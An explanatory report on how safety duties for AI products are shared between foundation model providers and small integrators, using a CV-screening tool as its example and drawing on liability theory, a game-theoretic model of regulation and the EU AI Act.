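# Safety responsibilities of small developers who build on foundation models

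## Who builds on foundation models, and which safety tasks must be shared

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training a leading one takes more capital, data and computing power than most companies can obtain, so most firms that sell AI products build them on a model that another company trained. The company that trains the model and offers it to others, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, is called the model provider, and the company that builds a product on it is called an integrator. The two share responsibility for keeping the product from harming people, whether through misuse or through wrong or unfair results in everyday use.

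An organisation that uses the integrator's product in its own work is a deployer, and the people who type into it are end users. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a longer chain, with suppliers of computing power and training data at one end and app stores near the other. It also includes hosting services such as Amazon Bedrock, through which an integrator can get a model without buying from the provider directly. One company may hold several positions in the chain. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs a store for products that others build on them.

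Suppose a five-person company sells a tool for screening job applicants, built on a model that it rents and pays for by use. An employer uploads a job description and two hundred CVs. The tool sends each CV to the model with instructions to summarise it and score it against the job description. It then sorts the applicants by score, and a recruiter reads the top twenty CVs. The five-person company is the integrator, the employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the end user. The applicants have the most to lose, but they do not use the tool.

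The tool's main hazards are unfair rankings and invented facts. The model may score an equally good applicant lower because of a foreign name or a gap in employment. When it summarizes a CV, it may also invent a certificate or leave out a job that the CV lists. These errors can happen without anyone attacking or misusing the tool. Invented facts are a known weakness of the underlying models. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic included fabricated outputs among the risks it listed for investors in October 2026.

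### The number and size of integrators

Official business statistics have no category for integrators, and Britain's industry codes have none for AI. The best figures on company size come from the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), which used websites and company records to identify 5,862 firms that sold AI products or services in 2024, 58% more than a year earlier. Of these, 4,114 (70%) had between one and nine staff, 15% had between 10 and 49, and 5% had 250 or more.

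The researchers left out firms that only use other companies' AI products, though they found it increasingly hard to tell these from firms that build new products on other companies' AI. Their total covers the whole AI sector, including model providers such as Google DeepMind and many firms that work on image or speech processing, so it is only a rough guide to the number of integrators.

Model providers publish much larger numbers, but these are harder to use. Google (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put the number of developers who build with its models each month at over 8.5 million. OpenAI (2025) said 4 million developers had ever built with its tools. Both figures count individual developers, so a bank with three hundred programmers may count three hundred times as much as a hobbyist. Rijo reports that Anthropic's filing lists 11,900 customers above $100,000, which leaves out small accounts. Microsoft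 counted organisations, and Williams and colleagues cite its figures, in which the number using the Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Ingham (2026), in *3,183 'AI' companies registered in UK in first nine months of 2026*, reports a 29% rise in such registrations, although it is hard to tell from a registration what a company will build. These figures suggest fast growth but do not give a worldwide total for small integrators.

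### Ways of building on a model

The simplest method is to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the integrator gives the model before any user writes to it. The screening company's software sends the prompt and a CV to the provider's API (application programming interface, a way for one program to make requests of another) and gets text back. The company controls the full wording of the instructions and can record the inputs and outputs. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay on the provider's servers. If an applicant scores 54, the company can ask the model for reasons but cannot inspect the model to confirm that those reasons produced the score.

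With document retrieval, the integrator's software searches a collection of documents, picks passages that seem relevant and adds them to the request before sending it to the model. The screening tool might fetch the employer's own grading criteria this way. The integrator then controls much of the material the model works from and can compare the answer with it. The model is unchanged, and it can still produce a statement that no passage supports.

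With connected tools, the model can also trigger actions. It returns a structured request, for example to find a free slot in a recruiter's calendar or send an email, and the integrator's software carries it out and returns the result. The integrator decides which tools to connect and what permissions they have, and can log each use. Mistakes can do more harm here, because a wrong score may lead to a rejection letter before anyone has read the CV. Integrators can also write programs that run a model through many steps or pass work among several copies of it, a technique developers call scaffolding.

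Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The integrator collects examples of the behaviour it wants, perhaps a thousand old CVs with the scores that recruiters gave them, and trains the model further on those. If the integrator rents the model, the provider typically runs this training on its own machines and gives the integrator access to the altered copy, so the integrator never sees the weights it has changed. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken the model's safety training, and in the screening tool it would teach the model any prejudices in the old scores.

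Some providers publish their models' weights, which an integrator can download and run on hardware it chooses. The integrator can then alter anything, including the safeguards, and the provider no longer sees the requests. Williams and colleagues think that a developer with the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its changes than one that fine-tunes through an API. This advantage is mostly theoretical for a team of five without a machine-learning specialist, because they would have to inspect billions of numbers, often without the training data that explains them.

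There is no settled line between using a model and modifying it. Williams and colleagues limit their proposals to developers who modify a model, excluding those who use one as it is, but they list prompting as a modification. A screening company that has written only a long system prompt could belong to either group.

### Six safety tasks

Somebody has to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, decide what it will be used for, test the product in its field of use, monitor it and respond when something goes wrong. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides the work more finely, into fifteen measures, and names the actors who should carry out each one. It grew out of a workshop that the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024. The workshop dealt mainly with models whose weights are public, but much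 of the division also applies to rented models. For a small integrator that rents its model, the ability to carry out these tasks is distributed roughly as follows.

| Task | Who has access | Who has the knowledge | Who has the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Provider; integrator in part, if it fine-tunes | Provider | Provider |
| Filtering | Provider and integrator | Provider for general harms; integrator for errors particular to its product | Provider can build filters; integrator can often only adopt them |
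| Choosing the use | Integrator, within the provider's usage policy; then deployer | Integrator and deployer | Little needed, apart from lost sales |
| Testing in the field of use | Integrator; deployer holds the real cases | Deployer and integrator on the field; provider on test methods | Provider has most, but the cost usually lands on the integrator |
| Monitoring | Integrator; provider for traffic on its servers; deployer for outcomes | Split among all of them | Provider; a large deployer may also have it |
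| Responding to incidents | Integrator for the product; provider for the model | Whoever can trace the cause, often only jointly | Provider |

In refusal training, the provider shows the model many requests that it should turn down, such as requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, until it also declines new requests of the same kind. An integrator can ask for more refusals in its system prompt, but it has to test the model to find out how firmly it has learned the refusals from training. This training does little for the screening tool, since the model ought to accept requests like "score this CV".

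A safety filter is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. Partnership on AI gives hate speech, explicit material and violent content as examples for model-level filters, and it expects application developers to add filters for their own product. Meta makes one filter model, Llama Guard, openly available, so a small firm need not build its own. But a filter for harmful content would not catch the output "Good communicator, no management experience, 54 out of 100", written about a woman whose CV records six years as a manager. To catch that error, a program would have to compare the summary with the CV. Unfair ranking is even harder to catch, because it may be visible only when somebody compares the scores of many applicants, and a filter of this kind checks one text at a time.

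None of the fifteen measures is specifically about choosing what the model is used for. The closest are a licence that forbids harmful uses and guidance on intended ones, and Partnership on AI assigns both to the provider. Yet the choice of use determines much of the risk. The same five people could have sold a tool that drafts job advertisements, or one that summarises CVs without scoring them, and the hazards would have been smaller. The employer also makes a choice about use. It may have bought the tool to sort applications and then begin to reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications.

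To test the model in its field of use, the screening company could send it pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the scores. A person could also check a sample of summaries, line by line, against the originals. Neither test requires access to the weights, but both require time, realistic CVs and somebody who knows what a good shortlist looks like for the job. Partnership on AI assigns continuing evaluation and the removal of bias to the firms that adapt models and build applications, but concedes that such work can strain smaller organisations in particular. Testing once is not enough. Rijo also found that the risks in Anthropic's filing include the retirement of models on which customers have built their workflows, and a company that has to move to a new model cannot assume that its old test results still hold.

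Monitoring depends heavily on where the model runs. A provider or hosting service that runs the model can watch the traffic and enforce its terms. Partnership on AI notes that such monitoring may be infeasible once an integrator has downloaded the weights. Even with full access to the traffic, the provider of the screening company's model could see CVs going in and scores coming out, but not who got an interview, because the employer has that information and may never pass it on.

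When an incident occurs, the integrator can immediately rewrite the prompt, switch off the scores or warn its customers, but if the fault is in the model, it has to report the problem and wait. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, discusses a proposal by Stanford researchers that integrators should be able to report failures publicly, much as programmers file bug reports, and that providers should notify everyone downstream when they change or withdraw a model. A provider can repair a model it hosts for all customers at once, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

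### What the provider and the integrator cannot see

Much of the difficulty arises because the provider knows the model while the integrator knows the product. Williams and colleagues consider it unlikely that providers can predict or address the risks of every modification to their models. Providers are also unlikely to predict or address the risks of every use. A provider can test whether its model invents facts in general, but it will not normally know that someone is using the model to score CVs in four languages for night shifts in a care home, against criteria the employer wrote in an afternoon.

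The integrator, in turn, knows only part of how the provider built the model and may damage a safeguard without noticing. Brown observed in 2023 that a company using a model through an API may understand the system in outline but lack the specialists to monitor its risks, or any means to correct errors in the underlying model. Money would solve only part of this problem, because a safety engineer hired by the five-person company would still have limited knowledge of the model and no way to correct it.

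Documentation can narrow the gap. A model card is a short account of a model's training, intended uses and known limits, and with a good one the screening company would at least know whether the provider had tested for bias in hiring. Partnership on AI found that documentation for downstream developers is sometimes insufficient, and Brown adds that publishing information does not ensure that anyone acts on it. He cites interviews in which 27 AI practitioners readily acknowledged harms but saw addressing them as someone else's job, almost always at another point in the chain. That attitude would be easy to defend in the screening case, because the provider never offered a hiring tool, the five-person company did not train the model, and the employer bought what looked like a finished product. Unless a law or contract assigns the paired-CV test to one of them, all three can leave it undone.

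## What theory says about where to place the duty

A common starting point in law and economics is that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. This party is called the "best cost avoider", "cheapest cost avoider" or "least cost avoider". The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* traces the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, should both do justice and minimize total costs. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), these include the costs of accidents, prevention, insurance and administration. The idea is still current in AI policy. One of the two core principles in the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, is to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best positioned to prevent it.

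The rule is clear for some hazards. It makes the provider responsible for a general hate speech filter, and the company that sells the screening tool responsible for the paired-CV test.

Responsibility for invented facts is harder to assign. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 CV summaries contain a qualification the applicant never claimed. The provider could halve that number by further training, and the integrator could add a check that compares each summary with the CV and catches half of the remaining errors. Either step alone leaves 20 errors, and both together leave 10. A rule that places the duty only on the firm that can reduce errors more cheaply leaves the other firm's step undone, even where that step would also have been worth its cost. Asking more of the cheaper firm doesn't always help, because each further improvement usually costs more than the last. Calabresi's aim of a low total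 cost still makes sense, but it may require a duty on each firm, and the rule does not determine how large each duty should be.

### The case for duties on the integrator

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful page or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model writing the email does not have access to. The model's provider could therefore stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the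 scanners that email services already run.

This supports duties on integrators only indirectly, because the defenders in the phishing example are email services, which need not have built anything on the model. The essay is also mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, which are the screening tool's main hazards. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they want models to refuse to produce. Some of the argument is also out of date, because an AI agent that writes the email and builds the page behind the link has more of the context than a chatbot had in 2024.

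*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for regulating uses. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and these uses have few hazards in common. A rule for the model itself can't account for those differences, so lawmakers fall back on what they can measure, typically the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Neither measure is a good guide to whether the model screens applicants fairly. Wang and colleagues would allow such technical thresholds only where rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe and plausibly comes from the technology itself, and the benefits of the threshold outweigh its harms.

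Tests of the model alone are open to a similar objection. Benchmark questions often bear little resemblance to the work people give a model, and prompting or fine-tuning can make the same model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task. A useful test therefore has to cover the model together with its application. The integrator is usually the first company that has both, which is probably the best argument for giving it the duty to test.

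### The case for duties on the provider

There are few providers and many integrators, so a repair to one model reaches many products. If the repair costs the provider €1 million and improves 10,000 products, it costs €100 per product, and few integrators could buy a comparable improvement at that price. Williams and colleagues consider foundation model developers a sensible first target for regulation because these companies generally have the resources to take effective measures. A regulator can also supervise ten large companies more easily than several thousand small ones.

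Control matters as well. Wang and colleagues prefer rules about uses but do not want to exempt providers. They point out that providers keep access to the core of the system, decide how to release it, and have great market power over the firms that depend on them.

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the lawyer O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree. They see some use in training models to refuse, and they think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. Citing the least-cost-avoider principle, they also suggest that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. The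 host may be the provider, a cloud company or an integrator that runs downloaded weights, so even this application of the principle does not place the duty on one kind of firm.

### Three options for modified models

Williams and colleagues compare three policies towards developers who modify a foundation model. The first is to regulate those developers directly. A regulator could then act against the firm that made a dangerous change without waiting for the provider to do so, and well-meaning firms would know their legal obligations. Even a simple duty to register would help regulators identify these firms. But compliance costs burden small firms most. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply or did not expect an inspection. Firms might also lack the access to the model needed to find the risks.

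The second option is to make providers guard against what others do to their models. They could check who their customers are, monitor how they use the models, and leave a margin in safety tests in case a later modification makes a model more capable. Many providers already claim to do some of this. But a cautious provider might forbid useful modifications or store its customers' chats for long periods. Many of the measures are also impractical once a provider has published the weights. And if the law restricted only the company that trains the original model, that company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it is barred from doing itself.

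Under the third option, governments would add no new regulation but would clarify how tort law applies or issue voluntary guidance. Both are comparatively easy to introduce, and tort law can deal with harms that nobody foresaw. However, an injured person who cannot inspect the system would have to show that a developer was careless with it, and guidance may never reach many of the small firms that need it.

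Williams and colleagues recommend combining the three options in sequence. Governments should issue guidance now for both kinds of developer. When they regulate providers, they should require them to account for likely modifications. They should then watch for harm from modified models and, if enough occurs, impose duties on a limited group of downstream developers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable cases of such harm are surprisingly scarce, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it. Their sequence is therefore based more on a judgement about future risks than on evidence of past harm.

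They also sketch a test for who belongs in the limited group. The original model must already be subject to regulation. The developer must also have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or have some other reason, such as a warning from the provider, to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk. A developer who meets the test would have to register and then show either that the change did not raise the risk too much or that new safeguards contain it.

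The screening company would probably owe nothing under this test. It has not knowingly weakened any safeguard, and if fine-tuning on old CVs weakened one by accident, the company might have no reason to suspect it. Its more likely failures, unfair scores and invented facts, can occur with an unmodified model, which the proposal does not cover. The proposal is meant to protect the safeguards of powerful models, so other rules would be needed to establish who must test a hiring tool.

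### How one firm responds to a rule for the other

So far the argument has treated each firm's effort as something that only a duty on that firm would change. In practice a firm may do less once the law makes another firm do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of parties who each anticipate what the other will do. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2026. The simplest version has one provider, one integrator and a single number for safety, and it runs as follows:

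1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the provider, the integrator, both or neither.
2. The firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The provider develops the model to a safety level *a*.
4. The integrator raises this to the final level *b*. If either firm prefers to stay out, both earn nothing.

The product brings in revenue *r* for each unit of final safety, and the provider receives a share *s* of it. Each firm's cost is the square of its own contribution, multiplied by a cost factor, *c₀* for the provider and *c₁* for the integrator. Their profits are:

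Provider: *s* × *r* × *b* − *c₀* × *a*²

Integrator: (1 − *s*) × *r* × *b* − *c₁* × (*b* − *a*)²

Because cost rises with the square of the work done, each further step costs more than the one before. With cost factors of 1, a firm that takes the product from 0 to 1 alone pays 1, while two firms that split the work equally pay 0.25 each, or 0.5 together. Sharing the work therefore halves the total cost even when the firms are equally efficient, and there is no single cheapest preventer.

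The solution starts with the last move, which is the integrator's. An extra unit of safety brings the integrator (1 − *s*) × *r* and costs it 2*c₁* × (*b* − *a*). These are equal when it has added (1 − *s*)*r* / 2*c₁*, so it stops there. The provider foresees this and, by the same reasoning, stops at *a* = *sr* / 2*c₀*. If *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

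Suppose the regulator then requires a final safety level of 0.40 from the integrator and nothing from the provider. The product's safety falls to 0.40, from the 0.50 the firms reached without a rule, because the provider now earns more by investing nothing. The integrator must still reach 0.40, so the provider collects half of that, 0.20, at no cost, compared with the 0.1875 it earned before. The integrator also receives 0.20 but spends 0.40², or 0.16. It complies because keeping 0.04 is still better than leaving the market.

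Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that in this version of the game, some floor on the integrator will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. With the numbers above, only floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire. Below 0.375, half the revenue from a barely compliant product is less than 0.1875, so the provider prefers to keep investing. At 0.50 or higher, a floor cannot backfire, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one.

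The danger grows with the provider's share of the revenue. The formulas give a backfiring range of roughly 0.30 to 0.50 if the provider takes 80%, but only 0.45 to 0.50 if it takes 20%. A small integrator with little bargaining power is more likely to face the wider range.

Other floors have quite different effects, again with equal shares and with revenue and cost factors of 1:

| Rule | Provider contributes | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Integrator earns |
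|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.40 on the integrator | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.40 on the provider | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| Floor of 1.0 on the integrator | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the provider and 1.0 on the integrator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues report that a rule covering only the provider does not backfire. The 0.40 floor on the provider raises safety to 0.65. However, it demands more of the provider than the same floor would of the integrator, because the provider would otherwise have stopped at 0.25.

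The fourth row may matter most for small firms. A strict floor on the integrator alone doubles safety but eliminates the integrator's profit. The provider contributes just enough to keep the integrator in the market and earns more than twice what it earned without the rule. With floors on both firms, safety is equally high and each firm earns more than it did without regulation.

The firms need a law to reach this result, even though it profits them both, because a private agreement would not hold. Suppose they had made one and the provider had already contributed its 0.5. The integrator would then maximize its profit by adding 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5, which would raise its own profit from 0.25 to 0.3125 and cut the provider's to 0.125. Expecting this, the provider would not invest 0.5 in the first place. Floors on both firms make the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest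 that this could help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

In the fuller version of the model, the firms also invest in performance, and there can be several integrators. Laufer and colleagues solved one such game, with a single integrator, for 105,651 combinations of floors, and again found some that backfired and others that left both firms better off. They also proved that backfiring occurs for a broad class of costs if some investment in both safety and performance is already profitable without regulation, and if work on one does not make the other too much more expensive.

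How far this applies to actual AI products is uncertain. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer writes that the theoretical model does not measure any existing law. The EU's AI Act, for example, places duties on both AI model providers and the companies that build applications, but the theoretical model cannot show whether those duties are above or below what the firms would have done anyway. This matters because a safety floor can backfire only if it is below the unregulated level.

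In the model, the two firms' efforts are also interchangeable, so the integrator can make up for whatever the provider leaves out. This assumption is fairly realistic for invented facts, because better training and a better check both reduce the same errors, but it fits other tasks badly. A five-person company cannot afford to replace missing refusal training, and the provider cannot test a shortlist for a care home it doesn't know about. In the model, the integrator also cannot make the product less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning sometimes does this.

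The model also simplifies revenue. It assumes that firms invest in safety without regulation because safer products earn more, but the people a screening tool can harm are job applicants, who do not buy it. If buyers paid nothing extra for fairness, firms would invest close to nothing in it without regulation, so a rule could not make things much worse. A real provider also sells to thousands of integrators in many fields. It would be unlikely to cut its general safety work because of a rule that covered only hiring tools, though it might if the rule covered most of its customers.

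The strategic point does seem likely to hold more generally. Laufer argues in the article for asking which contributions the whole chain needs, and how a rule for one company will change what the others do. He considers it a mistake to ask which single actor is best placed to prevent a harm.

### Firms too small to pay for the harm

Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for breaking the rules, but a small firm may be unable to pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment proof" because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect money it does not have. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

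Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing €10 million of harm, and a test costing €50,000 would cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from €100,000 to €20,000, so the test is worth doing because it prevents €80,000 of expected harm for €50,000. Skipping it would be negligent under the formula of the American judge Learned Hand. As Schäfer and Schönenberger explain, that formula makes an injurer negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevents.

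A firm with €1 million in assets can never lose more than that, so the test reduces its own expected loss only from €10,000 to €2,000. Because the test costs €50,000 and saves the firm €8,000, even a careful, well-informed firm would skip it. The firm would need about €6.25 million in assets before the test paid for itself.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. For a company with €1 million in assets, the test would then remove the whole expected loss of €10,000, but this is still far less than the test's €50,000 cost. The test would pay for itself once a firm had about €5 million in assets, as some medium-sized firms do. The risk of losing customers, which neither calculation includes, might give the smaller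 company a better reason to test.

Insurance could correct the incentive, but a small firm has little reason to buy it, because nine-tenths of the premium for full cover of €10 million would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. A government could make insurance compulsory. If those risks are yearly, a fair premium would be €100,000 a year without the test and €20,000 with it, so the firm would spend €50,000 on the test to save €80,000. It would also have to consider whether the product earns enough to justify the combined cost of €70,000. Without insurance, it could largely ignore that question because its victims carried most of the risk.

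All of this depends on whether the insurer can verify the test. If it cannot, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the firm tests, and a fully insured firm then has no financial reason to take any care. Compulsory insurance would then be worse than leaving the firm's €1 million at stake. For the screening tool, an insurer could fairly easily check that somebody ran a thousand paired CVs, but would find it much harder to judge whether the CVs were realistic or whether anyone acted on the results.

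A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. But if integrators needed €10 million to enter the market, the rule would exclude nearly every five-person company, including those that would test properly and could afford a €20,000 premium. Shavell criticised such rules as undiscriminating in 1986, and in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) he again warned that they may keep out parties with few assets who ought to take part.

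Two of his other remedies are more relevant to the choice between provider and integrator. One is to extend liability to a wealthier party that has a relationship with the firm. A large provider could pay €10 million, so it would have the full €80,000 incentive to make sure somebody runs the test. But Shavell requires that the wealthier party be able to control what the small firm does. A provider can demand test results and cut off a customer that has none, but it has much less control over a firm that has downloaded the weights. A liable provider might also refuse to serve small firms in risky fields at all.

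The other remedy is for the law to require the test before the product goes on sale. If enforced, this works even on a firm with no assets, and it does not depend on a court collecting damages years later. But the regulator has to know which test to require. Shavell adds that a firm that merely follows safety rules does not pay for the remaining harm, so too many firms may enter a risky business. In the example, a company that runs the test still causes an expected €20,000 of harm, and with €1 million in assets it would bear only €2,000 of that.

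## How the EU AI Act divides duties between model providers and integrators

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the last of Shavell's remedies by requiring companies to test and document certain products before selling them. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the most demanding rules and rewrote part of Article 25, which governs how companies along the supply chain must help each other.

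The Act treats models and systems separately. It calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and uses "AI system" for a working product, such as the screening tool. It defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The five-person company is therefore the provider of the screening tool, even though another company trained the model inside it. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if their systems' output is used there, so a British firm that screens applicants for a German employer has the same duties.

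### What model providers must tell integrators

Model providers normally have to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises foundation models. *Article 53* requires these documents to cover how the model was trained and tested and its evaluation results, and providers must give them to the AI Office on request. The second set, required by Article 53(1)(b), is for integrators. Providers must make these documents available without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on model providers' duties. They must help integrators understand what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

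The documentation that a model provider gives integrators must at least cover the items in Annex XII. These include the tasks the model is meant for, the usage policy, the licence, the number of parameters, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the tools needed to build the model into a product, and the type and origin of the training data. Annex XII does not list test results. The provider's methods for detecting bias in its training data go in the file for the AI Office instead.

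The screening company could therefore receive a complete Annex XII document and still not know whether anyone had tested the model on CVs. It could argue that the general duty to explain the model's limitations requires more than the minimum list. That reading seems fair, but a five-person company would have to argue for it against one of the largest firms in the industry.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns these lists into a standard form. The Model Documentation Form shows whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Providers that sign this part of the Code also promise to publish contact details for requests. If an integrator needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider promises to answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.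 This promise may be more useful to the screening company than the form, because the company can ask about CVs. But signing is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, and do not charge for the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. A model that anyone can download may also not qualify, because the Commission does not accept licences that restrict use above a certain number of users.

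The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open release already provides transparency, but a team of five without a specialist can learn very little from published weights.

### Two routes to the high-risk duties

The Act's most extensive duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or rankings for recruiters. The Commission classifies it as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. The screening tool fits this description almost exactly, and having a recruiter read the top twenty CVs does not change its classification.

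A recruitment program that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording is outside the high-risk category. One that schedules interviews, or sorts CV information into a searchable database, falls under an exception for narrow or preparatory tasks. A tool that summarises CVs without scoring them is harder to classify. It resembles the database tool, but a summary that leaves out six years as a manager could easily prevent an applicant from getting an interview. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception may be narrower than many providers expect and that it carries its own obligations. The exception also does not apply to systems that profile people.

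The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for developing, testing and maintaining the system. After the sale, it must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

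Before the sale, the company carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For a hiring tool, the company does this itself, without an outside certifier. The employer has lighter duties and must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

In effect, then, the integrator has to run the paired-CV test. The Act does not name the test, but an integrator could hardly show that it had examined the risk of discrimination without doing something similar. The model provider has no duty to test its model for hiring. Nobody has measured whether this division reduces the provider's own effort, as in the backfiring model of Laufer and colleagues.

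A company takes on these duties if it builds a new system on a model and sells it for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), it also takes them on if it gives a high-risk purpose to an existing general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, that was not high-risk before.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a case of the second kind that closely resembles the screening tool. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it through an API to rank applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the licensed software.

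The duties are the same on both routes, but only the second entitles the company to assistance under Article 25(2). That entitlement can therefore depend on whether the API the company uses delivers a bare model or a complete system. Many services fall somewhere in between, with filters, document search or other tools around the model, and the screening company may not know which of these are running.

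The second route can also apply to an employer that buys no hiring tool. Schnurr considers a company that gives every employee a general AI assistant. Personnel staff rank applicants by hand but use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. He finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Counting every such use would turn many ordinary employers into providers, but counting none would let an employer avoid the rules by using a chat assistant instead of a purpose-built tool. AI agents complicate this further because an agent may begin to sort applicants as part of a larger task even though nobody chose that purpose for it.

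#### When customers or suppliers change the tool

An employer can also become the provider by selling the tool under its own name or substantially modifying it. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and affects either compliance or the tool's intended purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. It then adds video analysis and uses the tool to assess its own employees for promotion, based on performance reviews and attendance records. The retailer probably becomes the new provider. Schnurr is less certain about a retailer that only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting supplied by the vendor.

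The five-person company will more often have to deal with a change of underlying model. If its supplier retires the old model, the company may have to reassess the whole tool, unless its first assessment allowed for this. The company would be sensible to specify in that assessment which tests a replacement must pass, such as a maximum difference in scores between paired CVs. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who has to repeat the work later.

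### The help that suppliers owe

When someone becomes a provider under Article 25(1), the original provider is released from its duties for that specific system but has to cooperate with the new one. The older text described this help in general terms. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition that marks the changes made by the Digital Omnibus, now lists three things it includes where relevant:

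- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This would fill some of the gaps in Annex XII. The original provider would have to tell the screening company if it knew that its system often invents qualifications when a CV is very long. It might also have to keep one version of the system available while the company tests it on its thousand paired CVs, since a change halfway through would spoil the comparison.

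But none of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That opt-out could become common because, under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them.

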